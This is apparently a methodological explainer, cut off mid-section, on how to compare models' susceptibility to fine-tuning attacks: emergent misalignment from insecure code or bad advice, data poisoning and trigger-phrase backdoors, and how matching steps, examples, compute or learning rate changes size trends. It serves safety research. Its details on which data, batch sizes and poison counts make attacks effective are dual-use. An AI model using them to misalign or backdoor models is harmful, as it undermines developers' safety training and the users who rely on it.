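# How to match fine-tuning attacks when comparing models that learn at different speeds

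## Why faster learning confuses comparisons of susceptibility

Fine-tuning is extra training after a language model's main training, usually on a fairly small dataset, to change how the model behaves. When the dataset consists of harmful or deceptive answers, the model often becomes harmful or deceptive too, sometimes on subjects far from those in the data. Safety researchers run such training deliberately to find out how easily a model loses the behaviour its developers trained into it, and whether the problem gets worse as models grow. Induced misalignment is harmful behaviour that a model acquires through deliberate further training. The attack is the fine-tuning run meant to produce it, including the data and settings.

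Comparisons of susceptibility usually ask whether one model, say with 70 billion parameters, is more susceptible than another with 8 billion. Susceptibility here means how much misalignment a model shows at a stated attack strength, and attack strength means how much of the attack the model has received. Attack strength is ambiguous because two models can go through the same fine-tuning run and learn very different amounts from it. Anyone who compares them therefore has to choose a matching rule, the quantity to hold equal across models, and that choice can determine whether large models look fragile.

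### What happens during fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A model that always assigns the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always assigns it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats. Attack loss is the loss on the answers in the attack data, excluding the users' questions.

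In each training step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples and moves each weight (an adjustable number in the model) a little in the direction that would lower the loss. The learning rate sets how far each weight moves. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, so one epoch took 43 steps. Like many teams that work with large open models, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Learning speed is how much a model's attack loss falls per training step.

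### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the current work starts from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then answered free-form questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second language model, the judge, scored the answers for alignment and coherence. The model trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to a fair share of the questions, but a copy trained on secure code did not. This spread from a narrow set of bad examples to broadly bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

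The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 20% on eight questions the original team had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. When they repeated the GPT-4o experiment themselves, they classified 7.5% of answers to the eight questions as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code copy.

Weaker models mostly show a much smaller effect. Schreiber and Goldstein ran the attack on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using sentence completions that a judge scored from 0 to 10. The table gives the gap in scores between the copy trained on secure code and the copy trained on insecure code for nine of those models. A positive number means the insecure code did extra damage.

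| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 | +2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 | +1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | +0.22 | +0.18 |
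| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | +0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap on both seeds. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and gap was 0.67. This is suggestive at best, because there are only 13 data points and the models above 200 billion parameters drove the correlation. But it rose to 0.90 when the attack data were reckless medical advice, so size does seem to be related to whatever the gap measures.

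### One result, two explanations

When models are fine-tuned with the same settings, larger ones usually also learn the attack data better. This complicates the results of *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful. Every model was trained for five epochs with the same learning rate and a batch size of 4. Larger models picked up more harmful behaviour, and for two of the three datasets the trend was statistically significant after the last epoch. The paper suggests that larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or that fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily, and it leaves both explanations open.

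If a large model gives more misaligned answers than a small one after the same number of fine-tuning steps, it may have learned faster, or its aligned behaviour may be less robust to the attack. Suppose that after 40 steps the large model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time and the small one 8%. Suppose also that the large model has a fitted fraction of 0.9, meaning it has completed 90% of the achievable fall in attack loss on held-out examples, while the small model's fitted fraction is 0.5. The experimenters could then keep training the small model until it also reaches 0.9. If its misalignment rate climbs to 20%, size changed only the learning speed. If the rate stays near 8%, the large model's aligned behaviour was less robust.

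In symbols, let F_N(t) be the fitted fraction of a model of size N after t steps, and let h_N be the curve that turns fitted fraction into misalignment. The experimenters observe

M_N(t) = h_N(F_N(t)).

On the learning-speed explanation h is the same for all sizes and only F differs. On the weaker-hold explanation h itself changes with size. A single measurement at the end of a run gives M and cannot separate the two, and both may be at work. (The formula also assumes that misalignment depends on the fitted fraction alone, which is a simplification.)

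Some evidence supports a close link between loss and misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that in most cases misalignment rose as training loss fell. They also trained one 32-billion-parameter model under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that reached the same or lower loss with clearly better alignment, and found none. We would expect this result if misalignment depends mostly on how well a model has learned the data. But it comes from runs of a single model, and the learning-speed explanation requires the relationship between loss and misalignment to be the same across model sizes.

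Checkpoints that Schreiber and Goldstein saved show that, in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its insecure-code skill by step 8 with no significant misalignment, and became misaligned only in later steps. This could count against the learning-speed explanation, since the model had almost finished learning the task before it became misaligned. It could equally support that explanation, since a model that learns the task early has more steps left in which to become misaligned, while a slower model may reach the end of the run first. The skill measure cannot settle this because it expresses each model's progress as a share of that model's own final score, so two models at 100% may have learned different amounts.

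Bowen and colleagues measured harmfulness after every epoch. If the models differed only in learning speed, the gap between them should open early and close as the slower models catch up. On the harmful-questions dataset, the effect of size instead grew from 0.037 to 0.062 between the first and second epochs and then stayed about level, ending at 0.063. But the learning rate was falling to zero over the same five epochs, so the small models had little chance to catch up. Bowen and colleagues suggest a better test, which is whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour learned from similar data.

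### Evidence that larger models learn faster

The idea is older than the work on misalignment. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models from scratch with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that larger ones reached any given loss in fewer steps and with less data. They fitted the training curves with

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.076 + (S_c / S)^0.76,

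where S is the number of steps and N_c and S_c are constants. With the values in the paper, a model of 100 million parameters needs roughly 22,000 steps to reach a loss of 3.0, and a model of one billion needs about 3,900.

In that equation, model size appears only in the first term, the floor towards which the loss falls. The term that shrinks with training is the same for every model, so in this fit the larger model reaches a loss of 3.0 sooner because its whole curve is lower. "Learns faster" can mean reaching a fixed loss earlier or completing a larger share of the model's own achievable fall in loss, and a model can be faster in one sense but not the other.

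In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) counted how many times a model had to see each passage of its training data before its top guess for the next token was right 90% of the time. That number fell steadily with size across models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models still memorised faster when all sizes trained at the same learning rate, and they memorised more before they began to overfit, so neither learning rate nor overfitting fully explains the effect.

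Fine-tuning was the subject of Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and asked how much additional Python a model trained on Python alone would have needed to do as well. When fine-tuning data were scarce, the answer followed

D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38,

with D_F the amount of fine-tuning data and N the number of parameters. The exponent on size is about twice the exponent on data, so a model ten times larger gains about as much as one given a hundred times more data. An attack with a few thousand examples very probably falls in this scarce-data range. Hernandez and colleagues trained each model to its best stopping point, however, so their law describes how much a model gets out of a dataset and is silent on the number of steps.

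*Democratizing AI* (2025) gives more recent results for models of the size that people now attack. It describes further training of Llama models on Wikipedia articles, with the same batch size and learning rate throughout. An article counted as memorised if the model could reproduce its last 50 tokens exactly. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the articles on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47% and 67%. The difference is real, but requiring an exact match exaggerates it. If errors were independent, a model that got 95% of tokens right would reproduce 50 in a row about 8% of the time, and one that got 99% right would do so about 60% of the time.

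In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models learn faster in reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for correct answers instead of text to copy. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters learned more mathematics per training problem as size increased, but the gain flattened beyond 32 billion. If attacks behave likewise, differences in learning speed should distort a comparison of models with 1 and 30 billion parameters more than one of models with 32 and 72 billion.

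### Where the pattern fails

Some exceptions seem to result from the training settings. In *Democratizing AI*, the 405-billion-parameter model memorised more slowly than the 70-billion one, which the paper attributes to using the same hyperparameters for all sizes. The fine-tuning method also matters. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, under identical settings for five epochs, LoRA produced more memorisation mainly in the larger models, while model size made hardly any difference for methods that train only a learned prompt.

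Which model learns faster can also depend on the task and the data. When Tirumala and colleagues trained models to fill in masked words, the small models memorized faster at first on the smaller of two datasets. The larger models were faster only when the target was to memorize around two thirds of the data or more. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python data were plentiful, small models did worse if they had first been trained on text.

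A more serious complication is that a small model may never reach the large model's loss. *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a 2026 study of tasks planted in training data at different frequencies, found that on frequent tasks size only sped up learning, but on rare ones the small models followed the large ones for a while and then levelled off at a higher loss. If some attack data behave like the rare tasks, no amount of extra training will bring the small model to the large model's loss, and the two models differ in more than learning speed.

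Faster learning does not always lead to greater vulnerability. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, the Gemma-2 series showed the opposite pattern, with larger versions less affected. They suspect that distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) may be responsible, or that the 2-billion-parameter version is unusually weak. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents in the pre-training data compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally. Fast learners would be expected to need fewer documents, but the largest models in that study also saw more than 20 times as much clean data, which may have offset any effect of faster learning.

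### Two checkpoints of the same size

Learning speeds can differ even between models of the same size. Alignment training leaves a model's parameter count unchanged, but the checkpoints before and after it give different probabilities to the harmful answers in the attack data, and those probabilities affect how strongly each example changes the weights. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient therefore has size 0.99 for a checkpoint that gives a harmful token a probability of 0.01, and 0.5 for one that gives it a probability of 0.5. Common optimisers rescale gradients, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The aligned checkpoint may therefore change faster at first simply because it starts with lower probabilities for the harmful answers. The reverse can also happen,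 because a base model with no chat training has to learn the format of the answers as well as their content.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that models tend to revert towards their pre-training behaviour, and that larger models do so more strongly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises that work as showing that models with more alignment training start out better but deteriorate faster under harmful fine-tuning. The proposed cause is a restoring force from pre-training. Larger initial updates would also produce a steeper early decline, so they are another possible explanation.

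Direct comparisons between models of the same size give conflicting results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied supervised fine-tuning on bad advice to the ordinary GPT-4o and to a "helpful-only" version that had never had safety training. The two ended up about equally misaligned. With reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. For the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers reported the latest checkpoint that was still mostly coherent, so the two versions may not have trained for the same number of steps.

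Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 degraded more than its base version, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct degraded slightly less than its own. They also found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), but initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies (r = −0.15). Well-aligned models may therefore just change more under any fine-tuning.

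### Five matching rules

Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same examples, steps and learning rate, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein kept the examples and steps equal and set the learning rate separately for each model. A study can hold any of five quantities equal:

- Matching examples means giving each model the same number of attack examples, whatever it learns from them.
- Matching steps means giving each model the same number of weight updates, which is a different rule as soon as batch sizes differ.
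- Matching the learning rate means using one setting for the size of those updates, even if it is gentle for one model and harsh for another.
- Matching loss reduction means training each model until its attack loss has fallen by the same amount, or by the same fitted fraction, however many steps that takes.
- Matching divergence means training each model until its outputs lie equally far from those of its original version, as measured in nats by the KL divergence between the two distributions.

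## Matching examples, steps and compute

Before training starts, an experimenter can set an attack's number of distinct examples, total examples processed (counting repeats), optimiser steps, tokens, share of harmful examples in a mixed dataset, and compute (the total arithmetic the run requires). Most comparisons fix several of these at once by running the same script on the same dataset for every model. But two attacks can match on one quantity and differ a hundredfold on another, so "the same attack" means little unless the experimenter says which quantity was matched.

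### Steps, examples and tokens

One formula links three of them:

steps = unique examples × epochs / batch size

The number of examples seen is the number of unique examples times the number of epochs. For example, three runs with batches of 16 could train for one epoch on 6,000 examples, ten epochs on 600, and 100 epochs on 60. Each run takes 375 steps and processes 6,000 examples, but the first uses 100 times as many unique examples as the last. A study that matched on steps or examples seen would treat all three as equally strong.

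Three teams used datasets of similar size but trained for very different numbers of steps. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of bad advice. Schreiber and Goldstein used a dataset of about that size, as did Bowen and colleagues.

| Study | Unique examples | Epochs | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 5,400 | 1 | 128 | 43 |
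| Paulo and colleagues | 5,900 | 1 | 16 | 369 |
| Bowen and colleagues | 5,000 | 5 | 4 | 6,250 |

A step on 128 examples also differs from a step on four because the larger batch gives a steadier estimate of the direction that lowers the loss. But common optimisers rescale the gradient, so how far the weights move depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on the batch size. Step counts are therefore comparable only between runs with the same batch size and learning rate, and matching the learning rate raises its own problems.

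Some direct evidence indicates that examples and steps are not interchangeable. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues continued pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a mixture of clean and poisoned text, varying the share of poisoned samples within a poisoned batch from 10% to 50%. The attack needed more poisoned samples when that share was higher. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so some samples are wasted when many are put in the same batch. They saw the effect only in batches with a high share of poisoned samples, which they expect to be rare in real poisoning. In attacks that induce emergent misalignment, though, usually every example in every batch is harmful. If their hypothesis carries over, 6,000 examples in batches of 16 are a stronger attack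 than the same 6,000 in batches of 128.

Matching examples doesn't always match tokens, because model families split text into tokens differently. The same 6,000 examples might come to 1.8 million tokens for one family and 2 million for another. Models of different sizes within a family usually share a tokeniser, so matching examples across them also matches tokens.

### Repetition and variety

Whether the three hypothetical runs above are equally strong depends on how much a model gains from new examples and how much from repeated ones. Paulo and colleagues tested this on the open model OLMo 3 7B, mostly with bad career advice. After one pass through the full dataset, the model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of the test prompts. A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples and 19 steps, produced a slightly higher rate, so cutting both distinct examples and steps by a factor of 20 did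 not weaken the attack.

Cutting the data to 1%, which left 59 examples and only four steps, weakened the attack. The learning rate in these runs rose over the first ten steps, so if the team kept that schedule, the four-step run ended before the learning rate reached its full value. A failure at 1% could therefore come from too few steps or too few different examples. To tell these apart, the team repeated the 59 examples until the run had as many steps as the full-data run.

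The answer depended on which 59 examples the team used. They had ranked the dataset by influence, a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each example pushes the model towards harmful answers. With steps held constant, training on the top 1% produced most of the misalignment rate seen with the full dataset, while training on the bottom 1% barely raised the rate. Both subsets had the same number of unique examples and contained only bad career advice that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe.

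Larger subsets show the same spread. Paulo and colleagues trained on separate tenths of the data. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential gave one 20 points lower. They repeated each filtering experiment with 12 seeds, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. At least for this model and this kind of advice, variety seems to matter less than one might think, and the choice of examples matters more.

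Work on harmless data also suggests that repetition can be very effective. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did better on mathematics and science questions when they trained for more epochs on fewer unique samples, with the number of updates held constant. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), small models could train on their fine-tuning data for 64 epochs before they overfitted. Neither experiment involved misalignment, and a model might need more varied data to become broadly harmful than to get better at mathematics. Still, an experimenter who matches unique examples but lets the number of epochs vary is probably giving the models very different attacks.

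Repeating examples could also change the apparent effect of model size. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorise text after fewer exposures, and once a model has memorised an answer, further passes over it change little. With 60 examples and 100 epochs, a large model may memorise the answers early and change little for most of its 375 steps, while a small model is still learning. With 6,000 examples and one epoch, neither model memorises the answers. Equal steps would then favour the small model in the first design and the large one in the second. Training every size on 60, 600 and 6,000 examples for the same number of steps would show whether the size trend persists.

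### Equal compute

Training compute is easy to estimate. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. In total,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. LoRA avoids part of the backward pass, because frozen weights need no gradients of their own, so the factor is closer to 4. This saving is about the same at every size and does not affect comparisons.

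Suppose the 6,000 examples have 300 tokens each, or 1.8 million in total. One pass through them takes about 8.6 × 10^16 operations for a model with 8 billion parameters and 7.6 × 10^17 for one with 70 billion. If the experimenter limits the large model to the compute the small one used, it can process only about 206,000 tokens, or 686 examples. It then trains for 43 steps, compared with 375 for the small model.

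Whether we match steps or compute can reverse the result of a comparison. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, a model with a billion parameters needs 5.6 times fewer steps than one with 100 million to reach a loss of 3.0, but each step takes ten times as much compute. The larger model is therefore ahead when steps are matched but behind when compute is matched. These figures are for training from scratch, and the trade-off may differ in fine-tuning. The reversal may not happen in short attacks. If 19 steps are enough to misalign a 7-billion-parameter model, as in the experiment with career advice, then 43 steps may well be enough for a 70-billion-parameter one.

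Some large models also take little compute to train for their size. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token, so a training step takes roughly half as much compute as on Llama-3.1-70B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Equal compute would therefore give DeepSeek-V3.1 almost twice as many steps. Schreiber and Goldstein plotted such models by total parameters, reasoning that the whole parameter space may influence what emerges in fine-tuning. If they had plotted models by parameters used per token, the one with the largest gap in their study would be in the middle of the range.

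Compute rarely limits an attack of this kind. A single data-centre GPU can perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and at that rate the full pass on the 70-billion-parameter model takes about half an hour. An attacker is more likely to run short of good examples, or of opportunities to insert them into somebody else's data unnoticed.

### Counting harmful examples by number or by share

An experimenter who mixes harmful examples into harmless data can match the number of harmful examples or their share of the data. Bowen and colleagues made between 25 and 100 of their 5,000 examples harmful. Number and share always rise together in that design, so we cannot tell from the results which of the two matters.

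In their pre-training experiments, Souly and colleagues separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a fixed number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of a larger model's data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase, which would make the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested.

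Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The two models are equally susceptible when measured by the number of poisoned documents, but the large model looks far more fragile when measured by their share of the training data, because a share about 22 times smaller was enough to compromise it. An experimenter who had matched on share from the start would have given the small model 250 poisoned documents and the 13-billion-parameter model about 5,400, and any difference in outcome would have been hard to attribute to model size.

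The extra clean data might still have diluted the poison and hidden greater sensitivity in the larger models. To test for dilution, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. In later fine-tuning experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Dilution therefore seems weak, so it probably did not hide much greater sensitivity in the larger models. Souly and colleagues do not rule out a modest effect of model size.

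I would not carry this result over to induced misalignment without further tests, though.

Producing gibberish after a trigger is a much simpler behaviour than broad misalignment. The attack failed at 100 documents and clearly succeeded at 250, so moderate differences between model sizes could also have gone undetected between those counts.

The effect of the share of harmful data on emergent misalignment can depend on the evaluation prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless assistant data and fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a system prompt about coding, misalignment rose with the share of insecure code. Without that prompt, the models looked aligned even when the share was high. Researchers who compared model sizes at a matched share using only ordinary questions could therefore find no misalignment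 in any model and wrongly conclude that size makes no difference.

The effect of the share of harmful examples can also depend on training time. Bowen and colleagues tested whether model size has less effect when that share is smaller. After one epoch it did, for both the harmful-questions data and a set of politically biased articles. By the fifth epoch, this pattern had disappeared for the harmful questions and reversed for the articles. They call the analysis exploratory, and it covers only a fourfold range of shares, but it suggests that experimenters can't choose the share and the number of epochs independently and expect the same effect of model size.

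### Size trends at equal inputs

In an early comparison, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues used 100 poisoned samples to train models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to label negative texts as positive. The smallest model made the error about 40% of the time and the other two almost always. Larger models also needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate. The team took this as further evidence that larger models are more susceptible, but a difference in learning speed alone would produce the same pattern. In a second experiment, meant to degrade the models' output generally, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected.

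With only three sizes from one series, no statistical test could settle much. Bowen and colleagues set out to do better with their 24 models, and fitted the regression

learned score = series effect + poisoning-rate effect + β · log N.

The learned score is the rise in harmfulness from its level before fine-tuning. Each model series has its own intercept, so β reflects differences between sizes within a series and excludes differences between series, such as Llama and Qwen. After five epochs, β was 0.063 for the harmful questions, 0.040 for the biased articles and 0.024 for a coding backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, a β of 0.063 means that a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.145 to the learned score, with harmfulness measured from 0 to 1.

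The fixed number of epochs affected which of these trends looked statistically significant. For the biased articles, the p-value fell from 0.40 after one epoch to 0.02 after five. For the backdoor, it was lowest after two epochs, at 0.056, and then rose to 0.13. Without the Gemma-2 series, which showed the opposite trend, the size effect was significant for all three datasets at every epoch, except for the backdoor after one epoch. Excluding Gemma-2 favours finding an effect, since the team singled it out only after seeing its results.

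Evidence on emergent misalignment is more mixed. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) helped establish that the effect occurs in several model families and even with the smallest possible LoRA matrices, so it does not require a very large model. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) compared open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment, with a p-value of 0.07. Schreiber and Goldstein, who report these figures, read them as a hint that larger models were less misaligned, but note that misalignment rates were low throughout and that the test had only about a 49% chance of detecting a real effect.

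In the same series, the attack showed a clear effect of model size among the Llama base models but none among the chat versions. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies of the base models was 0.07 at 8 billion parameters and averaged about 1.5 at 70 billion. For the chat versions, it averaged 0.20 at 8 billion and −0.02 at 70 billion. The chat versions come from slightly different releases, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which may partly explain the difference.

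The broadest comparison of 2026 found no trend with model size. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets. Every run used one epoch and the same learning rate and LoRA settings. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice, on questions outside the subject of the training data. The largest average shift was 0.565, in a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, and the smallest was 0.001, in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. Across all eight models, the correlation between parameter count and average shift works out to about −0.06.

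Two pairs of models in this study each come from a single family. Gemma-3 scored 0.217 at 4 billion parameters and 0.220 at 12 billion, which is a tie. Qwen3 scored 0.236 at 8 billion and 0.197 at 32 billion, so the smaller model moved slightly more. *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for the same two Qwen3 sizes. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, bad medical advice made the 32-billion model misaligned about 42% of the time and the 8-billion model at most 9%. The Qwen3 results conflict on which size is more susceptible, even though each comparison gave its two models matching data.

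Several things could explain the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues averaged over many datasets and ran each attack with a single seed, so their error bars do not include variation between training runs. They also scored only coherent answers. The share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 13 for Qwen3-32B, so the smaller model's score is based on fewer and perhaps unusual answers.

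The way a study adjusts for a model's starting point matters as well. Domingues and colleagues divide the rise in bad behaviour by the room left for it to rise:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before).

Suppose fine-tuning raises a small model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 50% to 75%, and a large model's from 10% to 40%. The large model has the bigger rise in percentage points, 30 against 25. But on the adjusted scale, which divides each rise by the largest rise possible, the small model scores 0.50 and the large one 0.33. Small models often comply with more harmful requests before fine-tuning, so the choice of scale can create or remove a size trend even when the fine-tuning inputs match perfectly.

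This is a concern for *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), which reports that the change in compliance with harmful requests rose steadily with size across six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance rose by about 64 points on two tests for the largest model and fell slightly on at least part of the evaluation for the smallest. These differences are not adjusted for the smaller models' higher starting compliance. The models also learned from their own outputs, which were produced with an extra cue in the prompt, and larger models reacted more strongly to the cue. The attacks therefore differed in strength even though each model had the same number of prompts and rounds.

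*TamperBench* (2026) matches models more loosely, using the same dataset for all of them but letting the training settings differ. In preliminary runs with 64 harmful examples, it tried 30 combinations of settings on each large model to find the most damaging one. The harmfulness scores, out of 1, were 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. Under a second attack, the two Qwen3 models scored 0.88 and 0.89. These gaps are small, which may mean that some size trends under a shared script come from settings that suit one size better. But the scores are also close to the maximum, where any two models will look alike.

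### Why experimenters fix the inputs

Despite these conflicts, fixed inputs have two advantages. Another team can repeat the attack from a data file and a list of settings. The experimenter also makes every choice before seeing a result, so cannot pick the stopping point that gives the most striking difference.

Some models can be included in a size comparison only by matching training inputs, because researchers can't get their intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave Schreiber and Goldstein only the final GPT-4o model. They tried to reconstruct the intermediate stages by fine-tuning on one slice of the data after another, but gave up because small slices produced no measurable change and large ones skipped the stage they were looking for.

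Another reason to match inputs is that a real attacker controls them. Someone who plants poisoned documents on the web decides how many to write but not how long the developer trains. A company deciding whether to offer fine-tuning on a larger model needs to know what 100 harmful examples would do to that model, and whether the damage comes from fast learning or fragile alignment hardly matters for that decision. The argument is weaker when the attacker runs the fine-tuning, because they can add epochs or try other settings until the attack works, as in the TamperBench search. In that case, a single fixed script will understate the danger.

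### Equal inputs, unequal learning

The main objection is that models given the same inputs do not learn the same amount. Schreiber and Goldstein recorded how far the training loss had fallen at certain checkpoints when they fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. For six models they give the figure after four steps, as a share of each model's total fall over the run:

| Model | Share of the fall in loss completed after four steps |
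|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 25% |

After the same number of steps, one model had progressed almost three times as far as another. Larger models were not consistently ahead. The larger GPT-OSS model was ahead of the smaller one, the two Qwen3 models were level, and the larger Llama model was behind the smaller one. The learning rates differed between models, which may have offset some of the effect of size. Matching on steps therefore leaves large differences in progress, and correcting for parameter count would not remove them.

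The same LoRA settings can also be different interventions on models of different widths. A LoRA pair of rank r on a square weight matrix of width d trains 2rd parameters instead of d², a share of 2r/d. At rank 32, this share is 1.6% for a width of 4,096, typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.8% for a width of 8,192, typical of a 70-billion-parameter one. The share halves when the width doubles at a fixed rank, although Bowen and colleagues expected LoRA to keep the relative number of trainable parameters roughly equal across models.

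Architecture can make a bigger difference. Qwen3.8-27B, the model that barely changed in the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, has ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The LoRA settings, which were the same for every model, did not train the part that replaces ordinary attention in the other 48. The researchers suggest this may explain the near-zero score. If so, the model may be no more robust than the others and may just have received a weaker attack.

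The same dataset can also be a stronger attack on one model than on another. Paulo and colleagues computed influence rankings for models from three families and found that the most influential examples differed between families and between sizes. Filtering worked best when the ranking came from the model they then trained. If a dataset contains many influential examples for a large model and few for a small one, the large model will look more susceptible at any number of steps.

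Pre-training data also affects how a model responds to an attack. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned variant. All the models then went through the same kind of narrow misalignment training. On a hard task, with model size fixed, the spread of misalignment to other tasks, relative to its strength on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the misaligned variant became more common in pre-training. Comparisons between model families at equal inputs will include the effects of such differences in pre-training data, and developers seldom publish enough detail to correct for them.

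For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no rise in bad behaviour, so the damage was not simply a result of fine-tuning on those prompts. However, the controls do not equalise learning, because a model that learns quickly will also learn the good answers quickly, and its control copy will still behave well.

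## Setting the learning rate for models of different sizes

Bowen and colleagues trained all their models at one learning rate, as did Domingues and colleagues. The same learning rate can change some models' outputs more than others'. It sets roughly how far each weight moves in a step, but the effect on the outputs also depends on how many weights feed into each output and on whether the run trains the weights directly or through LoRA.

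### One training step in a narrow layer and a wide one

Most fine-tuning runs use an optimiser called Adam or a close variant. For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out small corrections, it then updates the weight by

w ← w − η · m / √v,

where η is the learning rate. If recent gradients agree, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about η however large the gradients are. If they disagree, they partly cancel and the weight moves less.

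A layer computes each of its outputs by multiplying n inputs by n weights and adding the products, where n is the layer's width. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. Adam therefore moves weights on positive inputs one way and weights on negative inputs the other way, so all n changes push the output in the same direction. For a similar input, the output shifts by about

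change ≈ η × n × (average size of an input).

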